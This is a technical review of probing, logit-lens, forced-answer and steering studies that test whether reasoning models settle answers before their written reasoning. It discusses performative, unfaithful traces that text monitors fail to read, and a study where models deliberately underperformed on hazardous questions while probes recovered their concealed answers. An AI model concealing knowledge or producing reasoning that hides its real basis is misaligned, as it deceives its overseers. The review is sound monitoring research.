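At each sentence, the label is "no guess" if confidence is at or below τ. Above τ, it is "mid-guess" if the forced answer differs from the eventual one, and "final guess" if they match. If confidence rises from 0.2 to 1.0 over a trace, τ is 0.6, so a forced answer that differs from the eventual one and has a confidence of 0.7 counts as a mid-guess.

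The probe reads the last token of each sentence. It pools recent sentences with attention weights and reads the current sentence separately so that averaging doesn't obscure it. Scalena and colleagues restrict the pooling to a window because a probe that reads the whole prefix might mix early and late reasoning. They describe the stages as linearly decodable, but their probe contains a ReLU, so the results do not quite establish that.

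They trained the probes on MATH-500 and tested them on AIME 2025, ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA-Diamond as well. A probe "fires" when it predicts a final guess twice in a row. They compared that moment with their commitment point, the sentence that raises the model's confidence the most.

| Model and test questions | Detected (%) | Fired early (%) | Missed (%) | Median delay (% of trace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
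| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 92 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, other sets | 69–97 | 3–20 | 0 | 3–23 |
| gemma-4-26B, MATH-500 | 62 | 16 | 25 | 30 |
| gemma-4-26B, other sets | 98–99 | 0 | 1–2 | 25–36 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 98 | 2 | 0 | 19 |
| Qwen3-14B, other sets | 78–98 | 0–21 | 0–2 | 5–47 |

The paper defines detection as firing within two sentences of the commitment point, which is hard to reconcile with delays this long. In most rows, the detected, early and missed traces add up to about 100%, so "detected" seems to include any trace where the probe fired at the commitment point or later. The probes rarely miss a final guess, but they can fire late. On MATH-500, they fired at exactly the right sentence in 27% of traces for gpt-oss-20b and 4% for Qwen3-14B.

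The gemma result on MATH-500 is doubtful. It is much worse than the same model's results on unfamiliar questions, and an appendix gives 95% detected and none missed for the chosen probe on the same benchmark.

The study also left out traces where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, or where its confidence rose by less than 0.5. The rates are therefore weak evidence about easy questions, where the answer may be available from the start. And because the labels come from forced answers, the probes can learn any labeling errors that forcing an answer introduces.

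### The logit lens

A transformer's last step multiplies the final layer's vector by a matrix of output weights, U, to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer's vector:

z = U h(ℓ), where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ.

Applying the model's own output weights to a layer's activations shows what the model would predict if computation stopped at that layer, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). This method doesn't require training a classifier.

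*MicroLens* (2026) gives an example from Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the country that contains a certain landmark. At the question mark, before the model had written any reasoning, the logit lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 27 onwards. The researchers chose a landmark outside Canberra so that the lens could not simply be detecting the landmark's own city.

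The method assumes that middle layers represent tokens in the same way as the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that this assumption can fail. The logit lens gave implausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and it systematically favoured some tokens over others until the very end of the network. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer and applies it before the output weights. This makes the reading more accurate but requires training, which the logit lens does not.

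The lens also gives probabilities only for single tokens, so it can track "Canberra" or the letter B but not an answer that takes several tokens. In the middle of a sentence, the activations mostly serve to predict the next word, so a low probability for the answer may mean only that the model isn't about to write it.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the lens at every step of traces from nine open-weight models. They counted the answer as present when its probability passed 0.3, and checked whether the text had mentioned it yet. The lens and the text agreed at 61.9% of steps on average. They tracked the probability of the correct answer, so when a trace ended in a wrong answer, they were measuring an answer the model never gave.

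They also checked the logit lens against two other methods. The tuned lens gave the same result at least 99.2% of the time, but it relies on the same output weights and could have the same faults. Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a separate prompt and has the model describe it, agreed with the logit lens at only about 75% of steps. In nearly all the other cases, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens did not. The logit lens therefore seldom detects an answer that isn't there, but it may detect one late.

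### Compared with forced answering

| | Forced answering | Probe for a chosen option | Correctness or stage probe | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | None | Labelled traces | Labelled traces | None |
| Access | Partial traces and token probabilities | Activations | Activations | Activations and output weights |
| Extra work at each prefix | A short run of the model | A small calculation | A small calculation | A small calculation for each layer |
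| Answers covered | Anything the model can write | A fixed list | Any, but does not name the answer | Single tokens |

A trace of 60 sentences needs 61 forced answers, each of which requires the model to process extra text. A probe uses activations that the model has already computed while writing the trace. An attention probe can also keep running totals, so each new token adds only a few multiplications. This makes probes better suited than forced answers to monitoring a model as it works or deciding when to stop it.

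Probes take work to set up. Boppana and colleagues had to store activations from thousands of traces written by a model with 671 billion parameters, train a probe for every layer, and train new probes for each further model. For a study of a few hundred traces, forced answering is usually less work. It also needs no access to the model's internals, so it can run through an online service that accepts a partial trace.

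Forced answering can also draw on more of the model, because the added text passes through every layer and the model can combine information across layers before it answers. Boppana and colleagues' probes read one layer at a time. If a forced answer outperforms a probe, that may be because of computation that happened only after the interruption, whereas a probe reads information that was already there. Prediction alone cannot show whether the model is using that information to decide.

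## Does a readable answer mean a decided one?

Suppose a reasoning model is working out which of four cities a riddle describes. Partway through the trace, a probe correctly predicts that the model's final answer will be Lyon. The model may have decided by then, but the probe could also have succeeded for other reasons.

- The model was about to write "Lyon", and the probe read the next word.
- The text so far had ruled out the other cities, so anyone reading it would have made the same prediction.
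- The probe solved the riddle itself, using activations that contained only the question.
- The activations contained the answer, but the model was not using it.

### The option about to be named

Han and colleagues tested for the next-word problem by training two probes on the same activations. One predicts which candidate the model will name next, and the other predicts its eventual answer. Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of artificial puzzles in which every candidate appears once, in the same role, so the wording gives no clue to the answer. Qwen3.5-4B, with its thinking mode off, wrote out its reasoning as part of its reply and solved 98.7% of them. The researchers kept only correct solutions in which the model named a wrong candidate before the right one, and read the activations just before it first named a wrong one.

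| Model and task | Cases | Next mention, % correct (chance) | Eventual answer, % correct (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 96.6 (23.4) | 22.1 (18.6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 86.7 (24.4) | 24.0 (19.2) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logic puzzles | 379 | 70.5 (21.1) | 16.6 (17.3) |

Chance is higher for the next mention because the next candidate mentioned is always wrong here, which leaves one fewer possibility. After subtracting chance, the two probes in the first row differ by about 0.70. The logic puzzles are weaker evidence because only 61 cases met the original rule and the researchers had to include positions that came after the model had named the right answer.

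The result also held in earlier layers, so it wasn't specific to the last layer, where the model predicts the next token. In Qwen3.5-4B, neither the next mention nor the eventual answer was readable at layer 16 of 32. From layer 20 onwards, the next mention was readable more than 90% of the time, while the eventual answer stayed near chance.

The eventual answer became readable just before the model wrote it. The probe's accuracy rose from 18.2%, which is chance, sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. An experimenter who measured only at the peak might conclude that the model had just decided, when the probe might only be detecting the next word.

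This shows that the confound exists, but not that it misleads every probe. Before the model named a wrong candidate, the probe for the eventual answer scored near chance, so nobody would have mistaken its output for a decision. The risk of that mistake is greatest when the next option named is also the eventual answer.

### How many steps ahead an answer becomes readable

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar late rise using a variant of the logit lens. They trained a small network to transform each activation before applying the model's output weights. They tested this method on 12 tasks with Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on those tasks.

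In one task, Parity, the model must determine whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. The probe stayed close to 50% while the model counted, then passed 90% once the model had counted the last digit. In another task, the model must determine whether two points lie on the same loop, and the answer became readable only after it had traced a complete path or loop. Xu and colleagues conclude that models plan only a step or two ahead when a task requires exact computation. On easier tasks, they found a rough signal of the answer early in the trace, which they attribute to pattern matching rather than a plan.

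The late rise on Parity probably reflects the lack of an early answer rather than a fault in the probe, since models that answered this task without reasoning did little better than guessing. But the model finishes the count just when it is about to state the result, so we can't tell from Parity whether the probe is detecting a completed computation or the word the model is about to write.

### When a probe finds nothing

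A low score needs a control too, because the probe may be unable to detect a signal that is there. To check this, Han and colleagues added a vector representing the correct candidate to the activations and retrained the probe. For Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, the probe found the answer 97.5% of the time with the vector at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that and 24.9% at a thirtieth, compared with 22.1% without the vector.

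If the model encoded the answer in the planted form, its signal was therefore weaker than a thirtieth of full strength. The model could still have encoded the answer in another form. The control worked less well on the logic puzzles, where the probe could not detect the planted signal at a tenth of full strength.

A bigger probe might find more, but it might also solve the puzzles itself. Han and colleagues tried four sizes, the largest with 6.3 million parameters, on activations from before the model began reasoning. As the probes grew, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 95.9% on the training puzzles but never exceeded 19.3% on new ones, where chance was 17.6%. The larger probes had therefore only memorised their training data.

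### Where the eventual answer is easier to read

The order reversed when Han and colleagues ran the comparison on Qwen3-8B with thinking on, under rules they had fixed in advance. Like Boppana and colleagues, they used MMLU questions and an attention probe that reads the whole prefix. They took readings wherever the model would refer, within the next 64 tokens, to an option other than its eventual answer.

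Across 467 questions, the probe for the next mention was 23 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter, and the probe for the eventual answer was 63 points more accurate. These figures don't measure how much information the activations hold about each target, because the eventual answer is constant within a trace while the next mention keeps changing. Even guessing the best single letter for each question would predict the next mention only 57.7% of the time.

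The probe could read the model's eventual answer, by a margin of 40 points, before the model had referred to any option, so it was not merely copying a letter from the text. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, which is good evidence that the probe did not solve the questions itself.

Han and colleagues could not identify what reversed the order. The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed between the two experiments. They tried to test two models on both tasks with a single method, but the probes for the next mention did not train reliably on DecisionDepth, so they calculated no accuracies there. An exploratory run on MMLU showed that the eventual answer was easier to read in Qwen3.5-4B, by 36 points at one layer. The same model had shown the opposite order on DecisionDepth, so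 a difference between models is unlikely to fully explain the reversal.

Their attempt to reproduce early readability in R1-Distill-7B gave yet another result. A quarter of the way through the trace, the probe correctly predicted the final letter 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. The probe read only the last 64 tokens, so it could have missed information that a probe reading the full prefix would have found.

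### What the text already gives away

A text-only baseline is a classifier that predicts the same thing as the probe without access to the activations. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, used one in a study where Qwen3-8B reads a group conversation and decides whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Before the model began to reason, a probe predicted its decision with an AUC of 0.664. The baseline, using only the words of the conversation, reached 0.631, a difference well within the spread of the results.

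Without the baseline, a score of 0.664 might have looked like evidence of an early decision. The method can detect an early decision when there is one. In a version of the model that Mendi and Bent trained to decide immediately, the probe scored 0.997 at the same position, compared with 0.621 for the text classifier.

In the version that reasons, the probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three-quarters of the trace and reached 0.976 at the end. Mendi and Bent conclude that the decision forms late, but they also warn that a probe at the end of a trace may recover what the model has just written. The text classifier had read only the conversation, so a fairer baseline for the end of the trace would include the trace as well.

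They also had to control for how the dataset was built. Many of the "silent" examples came from ordinary background dialogue and the "speak" examples from specially written scenarios, so a probe could score well by telling the two sources apart. They therefore compared examples of the same kind. On full conversations, unlike these shorter reconstructed ones, a modest early signal remained beyond what could be predicted from the text.

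Baselines built from a trace's text can be strong. Subhnil used 11 features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work or backtracked, to predict whether the final answer was correct. This classifier had an AUC of 0.78 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for an 8-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.81 for the probe on both. The probe's advantage was statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 that Subhnil had set in advance as the minimum for concluding that the probe used information in the activations.

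The study also shows how much a reading depends on the probe's training. Two probes read the same activations but had different labels and training procedures. Given a trace ruined by a single step and a wrong trace that was still recoverable at the end, one probe scored the ruined trace higher 76% of the time, and the other did so only 40% of the time. Neither score can therefore be treated as the model's own confidence.

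### Do activations hold more than the output?

A model's output probabilities are another baseline, and how an experimenter obtains them matters. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes two common methods for multiple-choice questions. Cloze scoring measures the probability the model assigns to each answer's text without showing the model the other options. Lettered scoring shows the model all the options and compares the probabilities it assigns to their letters.

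In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between activations for right and wrong answers over 50 examples to get a direction, then chose the candidate answer whose activations lay furthest along it. On ARC-Challenge, this raised Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 41.0% to 61.1%. They conclude that the model's activations contain more information about correctness than its output uses. But the 41.0% came from cloze scoring, and the same model might have done better picking from a lettered list of answers.

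A probe can be accurate and still add almost nothing to a strong baseline, so a better test is to add the activations to that baseline and measure the improvement. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) did this for a Qwen and a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, activations raised the AUC of an error detector based on the output by 0.029 and 0.060. On questions about whether an identifier exists in a database, they raised it by 0.002 and 0.004, even though a detector that used activations alone did better on these questions than on multiple choice.

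*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of correctness over features of the prompt by at most about three points, which was within the noise. The paper gives a reason to expect this. A model has to represent its choice to refuse a question because it makes that choice, but it need not represent whether an answer is correct, since that depends on the world. By the same argument, a probe for the answer a model will give is more likely to find something the model represents than a probe for whether that answer is right.

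Another model's activations can also serve as a baseline. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, first from its own activations on the question and then from a different model's. They reported that the model's own activations were consistently better for factual questions but had no advantage in mathematics. A probe that predicts success at mathematics may therefore be detecting how hard the problem is, which any capable model's activations could reveal.

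When a model is hiding what it knows, its activations clearly hold more than its answer shows. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on honest answers and tested it on answers where the model concealed its knowledge. When models deliberately underperformed on questions about hazardous subjects, the probe picked out the correct option 89.1% of the time, against a baseline of 36.0%. The researchers used more than two options because, with only two, a probe can find the correct one by reading the false answer and choosing the other. Their two-option probe fell to chance when they removed that shortcut.

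For a reasoning trace, the matching output baseline is the answer the model gives when forced to answer at the same prefix. If that answer predicts the eventual answer as well as the probe does, the probe has not found anything hidden.

### Moving activations into another run

Experimenters can test cause and effect more directly by changing a model's activations and observing what it does. Mehrafarin and Konstas did this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, using two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that do not write long reasoning traces by default. They gave each model the same question twice, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once for only the answer. They then replaced the activation at the last token of the answer-only prompt with the activation from one token of the reasoning, at the same layer, and let the model continue.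 They repeated this for every token of the reasoning, up to 400 tokens.

| Average over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers correct (%) | 46 | 52 |
| Step-by-step answers correct (%) | 69 | 77 |
| Transfers followed by a correct answer (%) | 17 | 28 |
| Questions with at least one successful transfer (%) | 96 | 97 |

For Llama, the share of successful transfers ranged from 4% on a task about geometric shapes to 47% on true-or-false logic. The average was well below the accuracy of the direct prompt without a transfer, so transfers lowered accuracy overall.

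The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tried about 185 activations per question and counted the question as a success if any of them worked. If each try had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 185 would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, an earlier study of school word problems, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) replaced the activations behind successful transfers with random vectors of the same length as a control, and only 20.7% still produced the right answer. The content of the activation therefore matters in most successful cases.

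A successful transfer may often give the model a good start on the problem rather than the answer itself. If the activations carried the answer, those from late in the reasoning should work best, but in the earlier study Llama's success rate fell from 33.6% for the first quarter of the reasoning to 22.0% for the last. Activations from verbs worked 41.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the numbers going into a calculation. Transfers from words such as verbs more often led the model to write out new, correct reasoning, while those from mathematical tokens tended to produce short replies that were rarely right.

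Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a linear probe to predict which transfers would succeed, and it reached an average AUC of 0.84 for Llama. Since early activations work better, the probe might only have been detecting how far through the reasoning each activation came from. They checked this with two control tasks, training the same kind of probe on labels unrelated to the content of interest. In one, they gave every activation at a given position the same random label, so the probe could succeed only by detecting position, and it reached 0.62. In the other, they shuffled the real labels among questions at each position, and the probe reached 0.55. Position therefore explains only part of the original result.

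They then combined each question's successful and failed activations into a direction, and rotated the direct prompt's last activation to point along it. Accuracy rose to 85% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, higher than with step-by-step reasoning, and the models wrote only 19 tokens on average. But the researchers had used the answer key to sort the activations into successful and failed. On a true-or-false question whose answer is "true", the successful activations are the ones that make the model say "true", so their average may encode little more than that word. Directions averaged over a whole task did not improve on the direct prompt, and neither did a first attempt to predict a question's direction without its answer.

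A successful transfer shows that an activation can lead to the right answer in a different run, but not that the original run used it that way. In one arithmetic problem, the model's step-by-step reasoning ended at 80 and its direct answer was −40, yet a direction built from that reasoning led it to the correct answer, 48. The model had not decided on 48 when it wrote the reasoning.

A more direct test is to change an activation within its own run. In an exploratory experiment, Han and colleagues took the activation from just before the model named one candidate and substituted it at the point just before the model would have named another. The next mention switched to the first candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the activation came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, hardly more than the 0.3% without intervention. This fits the idea that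 naming an option and choosing it are separate, but the researchers had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none.

In a planned experiment, they tried to push activations along the direction their probe used. They first tested the method at the point where the model writes its answer, where a push should have worked. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the experiment.

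### Controls for a claim about decisions

Han and colleagues recommend training a probe for the next mention alongside any answer probe, and deciding in advance what counts as success. The other studies suggest further checks, each addressing a different way of being misled.

| Possible problem | Control | Result that would support a decision |
|---|---|---|
| The probe reads the next word | Train a second probe on the next option named | The eventual answer is readable even before the model names a different option |
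| The text implies the answer | Give a text classifier the question and the same prefix | The probe is clearly more accurate |
| The probe solves the question | Test it on questions the model gets wrong | It predicts the model's wrong answer |
| The probe learns a pattern in the labels | Train it on shuffled labels | It falls to chance |
| The model does not use the information | Change the activations in the same run | The eventual answer changes as predicted, and random changes of the same size have little effect |

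Shuffling labels can expose problems that a comparison with chance would miss. Han and colleagues trained a probe to predict which option R1-Distill-7B would name next. With shuffled labels, the probe still scored 42.6%, when chance was 33.3%. Models tend to discuss options in order, which makes the next one easier to guess. The researchers therefore did not count the experiment as evidence, although its main result agreed with their earlier ones.

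If the probe finds nothing, the experimenter should check that it learned its training data and that it can detect a planted signal.

Intervening is the most demanding of these controls, but it still doesn't show that the answer was decided. If changing an activation at step 20 changes the final answer, the model was using that information. A later step might still have changed the answer without the intervention, and only repeated continuations from that prefix can reveal this.

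## Is the answer settled before the reasoning begins?

If a model has chosen its answer before it starts reasoning, the reasoning cannot have produced that choice. Researchers look for early choices in the activations at the end of the prompt and in the answers a model gives without reasoning.

### A probe on the last token of the prompt

Cox and colleagues tested five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These models reason step by step when asked, but their developers did not train them to write long traces. The models answered yes-or-no questions from four tasks: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from a short logic puzzle, whether an action is socially appropriate, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The probe's input was the activation at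 the final colon.

To build the probe, the researchers averaged the activations from training questions the model went on to answer "yes", and did the same for "no". The difference between the averages is a direction,

w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

The probe scores a new question by the cosine similarity between its activation and w, and a high score predicts "yes". The researchers randomised whether "yes" was option A or B, so the probe could not succeed by detecting a preference for one letter. The table shows the AUC at the best layer on 500 new questions per task.

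| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Logic | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |
| Social | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |

The probes predicted the model's answers even when those answers were wrong. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got a third of the anachronism questions wrong, and the probe could not have reached an AUC of 0.988 if it had missed most of those mistakes. But the wording of a question may reveal much of the answer. In one example, a character speaks into an iPhone during the battle of Iwo Jima, and a classifier that saw only the text could learn to detect such words.

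Cox and colleagues attribute the low scores on logic to models working out the answer as they reason, because reasoning improved accuracy most on that task. But the differences between models don't fit this explanation. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points on logic from reasoning, more than any other model, yet its answers were the easiest to predict, while those of Gemma 2 2B, which gained nothing, were the hardest. A weak model may answer logic puzzles partly at random, which would make its answers hard for any probe to predict.

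### Pushing the model towards the other answer

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues used steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it writes:

h′ = h + αw.

They took questions the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer, with a magnitude of α between 2 and 20. They report that steering changed the answer in more than half of cases. As a control, they pushed with random vectors of the same length, at right angles to w. These changed fewer answers for every model and task. The difference was largest for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, mainly because random pushes had little effect on them.

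The pushes were very strong. By definition, an α of 1 would move the average "no" activation exactly onto the average "yes" activation, and the researchers applied an α of at least 2 at every token the model wrote. As pushes grew stronger, more replies contained no readable answer. Pushes in random directions levelled off at changing about 50% of answers, as guessing would on yes-or-no questions, so a rate of just over half means little without that comparison.

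Steering also affected the tokens where the model states its final answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that it may have partly biased the choice of those tokens directly, without changing any earlier decision. They suggest stopping the steering before the model answers. A stricter test would change only the activation at the colon, by no more than the natural difference between "yes" and "no", and then let the model reason without further steering.

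### What the model writes when pushed

When steering led a model to a wrong answer, Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether the reasoning contained a false statement and whether the answer followed from the reasoning. They describe two main patterns. In confabulation, the model makes a false claim that supports the wrong answer. For example, one model equated "telling on people" with whistleblowing and concluded that it was appropriate. In non-entailment, the model reasons from true statements to an answer that doesn't follow. For example, another model stated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest."

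In a random sample of 200 classified replies, 108 had both faults, a false statement and an answer that did not follow. Another 47 were confabulations and 40 were cases of non-entailment. The judge labelled the other five sound, presumably by mistake. When it classified the same replies again, it gave 81.5% of them the same label. Replies with both faults became more common as the pushes grew stronger, which suggests that steering was damaging the model's reasoning.

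Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation requires intact reasoning, because the model has to find false claims that support the new answer. They also argue that non-entailment shows the answer changing independently of the text. Both patterns have simpler explanations. A direct push on the final answer would produce non-entailment. Confabulation could arise if the direction represents a general idea rather than an answer. When the researchers applied the models' output weights to the direction for anachronisms, the highest-scoring tokens included "impossible". A model pushed towards "impossible" at every token will probably write that things are impossible, whether or not it had already settled on an answer.

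The experiments are good evidence that the direction can influence both the reasoning and the answer, but much weaker evidence that the answer is settled before the reasoning begins when the model isn't steered.

### Early choices in reasoning models

Cox and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on the anachronism task, and even there, steering changed hardly more answers than random steering did. They suggest that reasoning models work out most of their answers in the trace.

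*Therefore I am. I Think* found stronger signs of an early choice in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call a tool. Just before the trace began, a linear probe predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on two benchmarks. The strongest pushes changed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. Pushing along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices.

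In one case, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it could not play music. When steered towards calling a tool, it reasoned that the request must require the volume tool, then set the volume to 100.

This steering also continued throughout the trace, so it had more tokens to act on when the model reasoned. On one benchmark, the strongest steering towards a tool call changed 62% of Qwen3-4B's choices with reasoning and 29% without. If the model had settled its choice before reasoning, the two rates should have been about the same. Much of the effect may therefore come through the reasoning itself.

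An early leaning may also differ from the final answer. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to read the model's leaning just before its first recommendation. In five of the six tested runs where the model recommended driving, the oracle's answer was walking.

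The model may have changed its choice very late, or the oracle may have detected only the usual association between short distances and walking. Even at the words that recommended driving, the oracle reported driving in only three of the six runs. Because the study used so few runs and only one question, it is at most weak evidence that reasoning can overturn an early leaning.

### Easy questions and hard ones

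Boppana and colleagues compared probes and forced answers with their text-only monitor on MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires more reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers often matched the final answer from the start of the trace, long before the monitor could identify it. Some probes did better than chance while the model was still reading the question. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved at more similar rates.

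To summarise the difference, Boppana and colleagues define a performativity rate. They plot each method's accuracy against the position in the trace, smooth the curves with a quadratic fit, and compare their slopes in bins that each cover 5% of the trace. The rate is

|ΔProbe − ΔMonitor|,

where each Δ is the average slope of that method's curve. They calculate it for forced answers in the same way.

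| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A rate near zero means the monitor and the other method gain accuracy at about the same speed. Boppana and colleagues interpret this as genuine reasoning, and a high rate as performative reasoning. Poor probe transfer to GPQA-Diamond can't fully explain the contrast between the two sets of questions, because forced answers need no training and show the same pattern. But the contrast is much weaker in gpt-oss-120b, whose rate on the harder questions is still more than half its rate on the easier ones.

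### What the performativity rate measures

A curve's average slope over a whole trace is its final value minus its starting value. Suppose a probe's accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95 and the monitor's from 0.30 to 0.90. The average slopes are 0.15 and 0.60, so the rate, which is the difference between them, is 0.45. The gap between the two accuracies shrinks by the same amount, from 0.50 to 0.05. When the methods agree by the end, the rate is therefore roughly equal to the starting gap.

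The rate does not capture a constant gap between the monitor and the probe. If the monitor stayed 30 points below the probe throughout the trace, the rate would be zero, even though the text never fully revealed the answer.

The starting gap also depends on the monitor's instructions, which require it to reply "N/A" until the text shows a leaning. On an easy question, a monitor allowed to use its own knowledge could often predict the answer before reading any of the trace. Adding a second monitor that had to name a letter every time would help show how much of the gap comes from the model concealing its answer and how much comes from the first monitor's instructions.

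An early correct answer on MMLU-Redux may also mean only that the question is easy. A model that has learned what a historical term means will give the right option whenever asked, even if it hadn't compared the options and chosen one before the trace began. Dalton also points out that an early probe reading doesn't establish that the model would currently give that answer, or that the answer would survive further reasoning. Forced answers address only the first concern.

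The eventual answer is also partly predictable at the start of harder questions. At the beginning of DeepSeek-R1's traces on GPQA-Diamond, at least one of the probe and the forced answer matched the eventual answer on about 60% of questions, compared with the 44% expected from two independent random guesses.

### Larger models are easier to predict early

Boppana and colleagues also compared the full DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) with four smaller models trained on its output. They used only MMLU-Redux because GPQA-Diamond was too hard for the smaller models. The table shows the accuracy of the best probe for each model, averaged over the whole trace.

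| Parameters | Probe accuracy (%) | Accuracy during the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 55.4 | Near chance at first, then a sharp rise in the second half |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | Flat, then a late rise |
| 14 billion | 71.8 | Flat, then a late rise |
| 32 billion | 73.4 | Flat, then a late rise |
| 671 billion | 88.0 | High early on, then flat |

The gap between the probe and the monitor was narrower in the small models, particularly in the first half of the trace. Boppana and colleagues conclude that small models need more reasoning to answer the same questions and that their traces are probably more faithful. They suggest that larger models can answer earlier because they have learned more facts. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models often gave the same answer with and without an explanation, which has a similar interpretation.

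Some of the trend may have other causes. The smaller models are versions of Qwen2.5 trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so they differ from the full model in more than size. A small model may also answer the same question differently on different runs, which limits how well any early reading can predict a single run's answer. Although the full DeepSeek-R1 began with a large gap, its monitor caught up faster than the smaller models' monitors.

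### Forecasts made with and without reasoning

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compared a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model's answers with and without reasoning, using ten runs of each per question. The model's answer without reasoning matched its usual answer with reasoning on 67% of questions in the main test, where reasoning added only 1.9 points of accuracy, and on 64% and 56% of questions from two news collections unlike its training data. Some questions have open-ended answers, such as the name of a court or a stadium, so matches on those are unlikely to be luck.

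The model's stated confidence was also similar with and without reasoning (rank correlation 0.90 on the main test). When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The paper concludes that the model largely settles its forecasts before it reasons.

The details depend on how certain the model was at the start. The researchers divided the questions into thirds by the entropy of the forced answers. Reasoning raised accuracy from 54% to 56% where the model was most certain, from 35% to 39% in the middle group, and from 9% to 13% where it was least certain. (These gains average more than 1.9 points, so the two results probably come from slightly different calculations.)

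Forecasting may require unusually little reasoning. Most prompts included news articles, and a smaller model from the same family was correct 86–94% of the time when these named the right answer and 26–33% of the time when they did not. Finding a name in an article may take little written reasoning.

The forced and free answers can differ by chance, even when reasoning did not change the forecast. The smaller model often gave different answers across runs. The share of its runs that gave its most common answer fell from 66% to 30% as the researchers raised the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 2.0. Chance may therefore explain some of the larger model's 33% mismatch rate.

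### Why a matching first guess does not make the reasoning idle

Some matches on multiple-choice questions are luck. Suppose a model has a settled answer on a share s of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest, then reaches an eventual answer unrelated to the guess. Its first answer will match its eventual one on a share

s + (1 − s)/4.

If 70% of the answers match, only 60% were settled in advance.

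A first guess can also match the final answer because the reasoning checked it and confirmed it. For example, a model's first guess might be right on 80 of 100 questions, and reasoning might keep those 80, correct 15 of the others and leave the last 5 unchanged. The first guess then matches the final answer on 85 questions, yet skipping the reasoning would lower accuracy from 95% to 80%. The reasoning changed none of the 80 correct guesses, but the same process corrected the 15 mistakes, and the model could not identify the wrong guesses in advance.

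On some tasks, the answer given without reasoning is nearly useless. In an experiment in *The Last Word Often Wins*, accuracy rose from 14% after two steps of reasoning to 27% after three and 56% after the complete chain. Mendi and Bent found that when Qwen3-8B should have stayed silent in a group conversation, it chose to speak 99% of the time without reasoning and 23% of the time with it.

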